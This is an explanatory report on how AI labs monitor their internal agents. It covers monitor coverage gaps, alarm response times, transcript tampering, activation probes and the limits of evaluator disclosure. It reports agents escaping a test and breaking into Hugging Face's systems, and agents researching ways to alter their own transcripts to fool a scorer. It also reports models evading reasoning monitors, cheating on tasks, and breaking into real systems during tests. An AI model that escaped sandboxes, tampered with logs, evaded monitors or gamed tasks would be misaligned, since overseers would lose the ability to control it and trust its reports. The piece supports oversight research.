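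OpenAI's monitoring had a coverage gap in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning was not running at the time. OpenAI believes the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate of what would have happened, but if it is right, switching the monitor on would have mattered more than having better detection methods.

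The most detailed coverage figures for any company come from an exercise inside OpenAI that began just as the breach became public. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe how an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitor. They could read its code, prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives their estimates for the system as it stood on July 21:

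| Internal traffic | Eligible for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Agents using OpenAI's Responses API, with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | 75–94% |
| The part of this traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 99.2% |
| Agents on a separate research service | No estimate |
| Reinforcement learning runs | Not covered when the exercise began |

"Eligible" means only that OpenAI intended a monitor to read the traffic. Between May and July, the monitor skipped steps known as compaction events, which probably left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unread. Multiplying the two estimates gives actual coverage of about 89%, not 99.2%. OpenAI's staff had noticed this gap before the exercise and fixed it while the visitors were there. In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. The two estimates of unmonitored traffic differ by a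 factor of about a hundred, though they cover different months and may not use the same definition.

Information from OpenAI suggested that the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2% of requests and, with minor exceptions, received everything the agents saw. OpenAI has since expanded the system and says it has patched the flaws that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

### From an alarm to a response

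For much of this period, OpenAI's monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user. An agent that kept working could therefore postpone the check indefinitely. METR couldn't determine whether any agent had done so.

People also need time to act on an alarm. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. Most of the delay came from deciding to stop the run or from carrying out that decision.

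Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Its appendix on internal use covers sandboxes and classifiers that can block an action, reviews of proposed code changes, and offline monitoring, which reviews actions after they happen.

### Written reasoning as a weaker source of evidence

Monitors of internal agents rely heavily on what the agents write. During a test at Anthropic in early 2026, a METR researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, but this holds only while models have to write down their plans.

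Agents may also tamper with their own transcripts. In the Hugging Face incident, they researched ways to do this because they thought a scorer would read the transcripts. Henry cites METR's finding that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale alterations. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. Rein therefore argues that developers should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect the software that records and displays them like any other critical security system.

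Newer models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning because they can do more without writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

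OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it measures whether the model can do this, not how often it tries. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests.

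Being limited to easy tasks is only partly reassuring, because deciding to delete a log file may take very little reasoning, even though planning a long attack takes a lot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on December 2, warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Because of these trends, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more emphasis on monitors that read activations. Lindsey writes that tools for translating activations into text, like the one in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

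The audit fits that judgement, since the translations included invented details and missed some suspicions the model stated openly. A second line of defence with these faults can still be useful, as long as it catches some of what the text monitors miss and doesn't overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

Some research suggests that activation monitors do catch such cases. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when agents cheat on their tasks, for example by copying a remembered solution instead of solving the problem. Three leading open-weight models did this in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Goodfire compared simple made-up code examples to find a direction in activation space that accompanied cheating, and its probes caught some cases that monitors of the written reasoning missed. The tests did not involve live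 customer traffic, and Goodfire has an interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools.

Activation monitors also need access to the right model, so a company that wants to use them to investigate an incident afterwards has to keep the exact model available as well as the transcripts. In earlier experiments, rerunning a saved transcript through the same model recovered most of what a live monitor would have read. Investigators couldn't do that after the Hugging Face breach. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but they had no access to the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers didn't either. Henry notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page account.

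### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published its assessment of that claim on October 20, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

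Their best guess is that Anthropic is right about the level of risk, but they attribute that level mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They call the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, current monitors may look adequate because the monitors haven't yet been used on a model that could do catastrophic damage.

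METR's reviewers read the internal version of the risk report, which includes examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not alter any conclusions. The company does not appear to have published a reply. METR expects different terms for future work because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

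### No reported use of mechanistic anomaly detection

We found no published account of a developer running unsupervised MAD in production. The contents of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, list several kinds of monitoring and blocking for internal use, but don't mention anomaly detection. The weapons classifiers are trained on labelled examples to detect a kind of misuse that their builders could describe.

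Anthropic's translation monitors come closer to mechanistic anomaly detection, because a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations without labelled examples of misbehaviour. But the method produces descriptions rather than anomaly scores, and it does not compare the mechanism behind an output with those behind normal behaviour.

A company could be testing MAD privately, since developers don't publish everything they run. But the weak results on quirky models and the resources the weight-change method requires are enough to explain why no one has reported using MAD.

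### Misses, thresholds and disclosure

Nobody can count a deployed monitor's misses directly, but a miss can come to light by accident, as one did in Anthropic's investigation of its own cybersecurity tests. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed. It contained the fourth incident, from January.

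Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier scan, but it still depends on the first pass recognising internet access and on Claude correctly judging the conduct of other Claude models.

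Companies also test offline monitors on synthetic attacks, which are artificial transcripts containing harmful actions. As with other planted faults, the catch rate applies only to attacks the designers imagined.

Comparing what two monitors catch can give a rough estimate of how many bad runs both missed. Suppose a text monitor finds 30 bad runs and an activation monitor finds 40, with 20 in common. The activation monitor caught two-thirds of the runs that the text monitor found. If it also caught two-thirds of all bad runs, there were 60 in total, and 10 escaped both monitors. The estimate will be too low if the two monitors tend to miss the same runs, as they probably would if both read the same written reasoning. Running an activation monitor alongside a text monitor could therefore help a company catch more bad runs and estimate how many it still misses.

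A refusal rate such as 0.05% also means little without a catch rate measured at the same threshold. The red-team results partly provide that catch rate for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Publishing the exact threshold could help attackers, so there is a fair reason to withhold it from the public, but not from an evaluator. Commercial secrecy limits disclosure too. Cunningham and colleagues used made-up costs for some of their 2025 methods because the real ones would have revealed details of Anthropic's models.

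The evaluators' reports are also incomplete. The three-week exercise at OpenAI produced a 61-page internal report, but METR had agreed to publish only a brief account. OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential or sensitive, and METR had no independent right to describe what was missing. METR endorses every finding it published, but readers can't tell whether those findings are typical of the full report. METR's experience with Anthropic shows that withheld examples can make a monitoring system look better than it is.

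monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose having independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. One claim is that monitors cover every place where the company uses its models internally. Another is that they would detect a rogue deployment. The evaluators would also test whether the monitors themselves can be trusted, since developers often build them from their own models. A first pilot, with OpenAI, is under way or in preparation, and its value will depend partly on how much the evaluators may publish.
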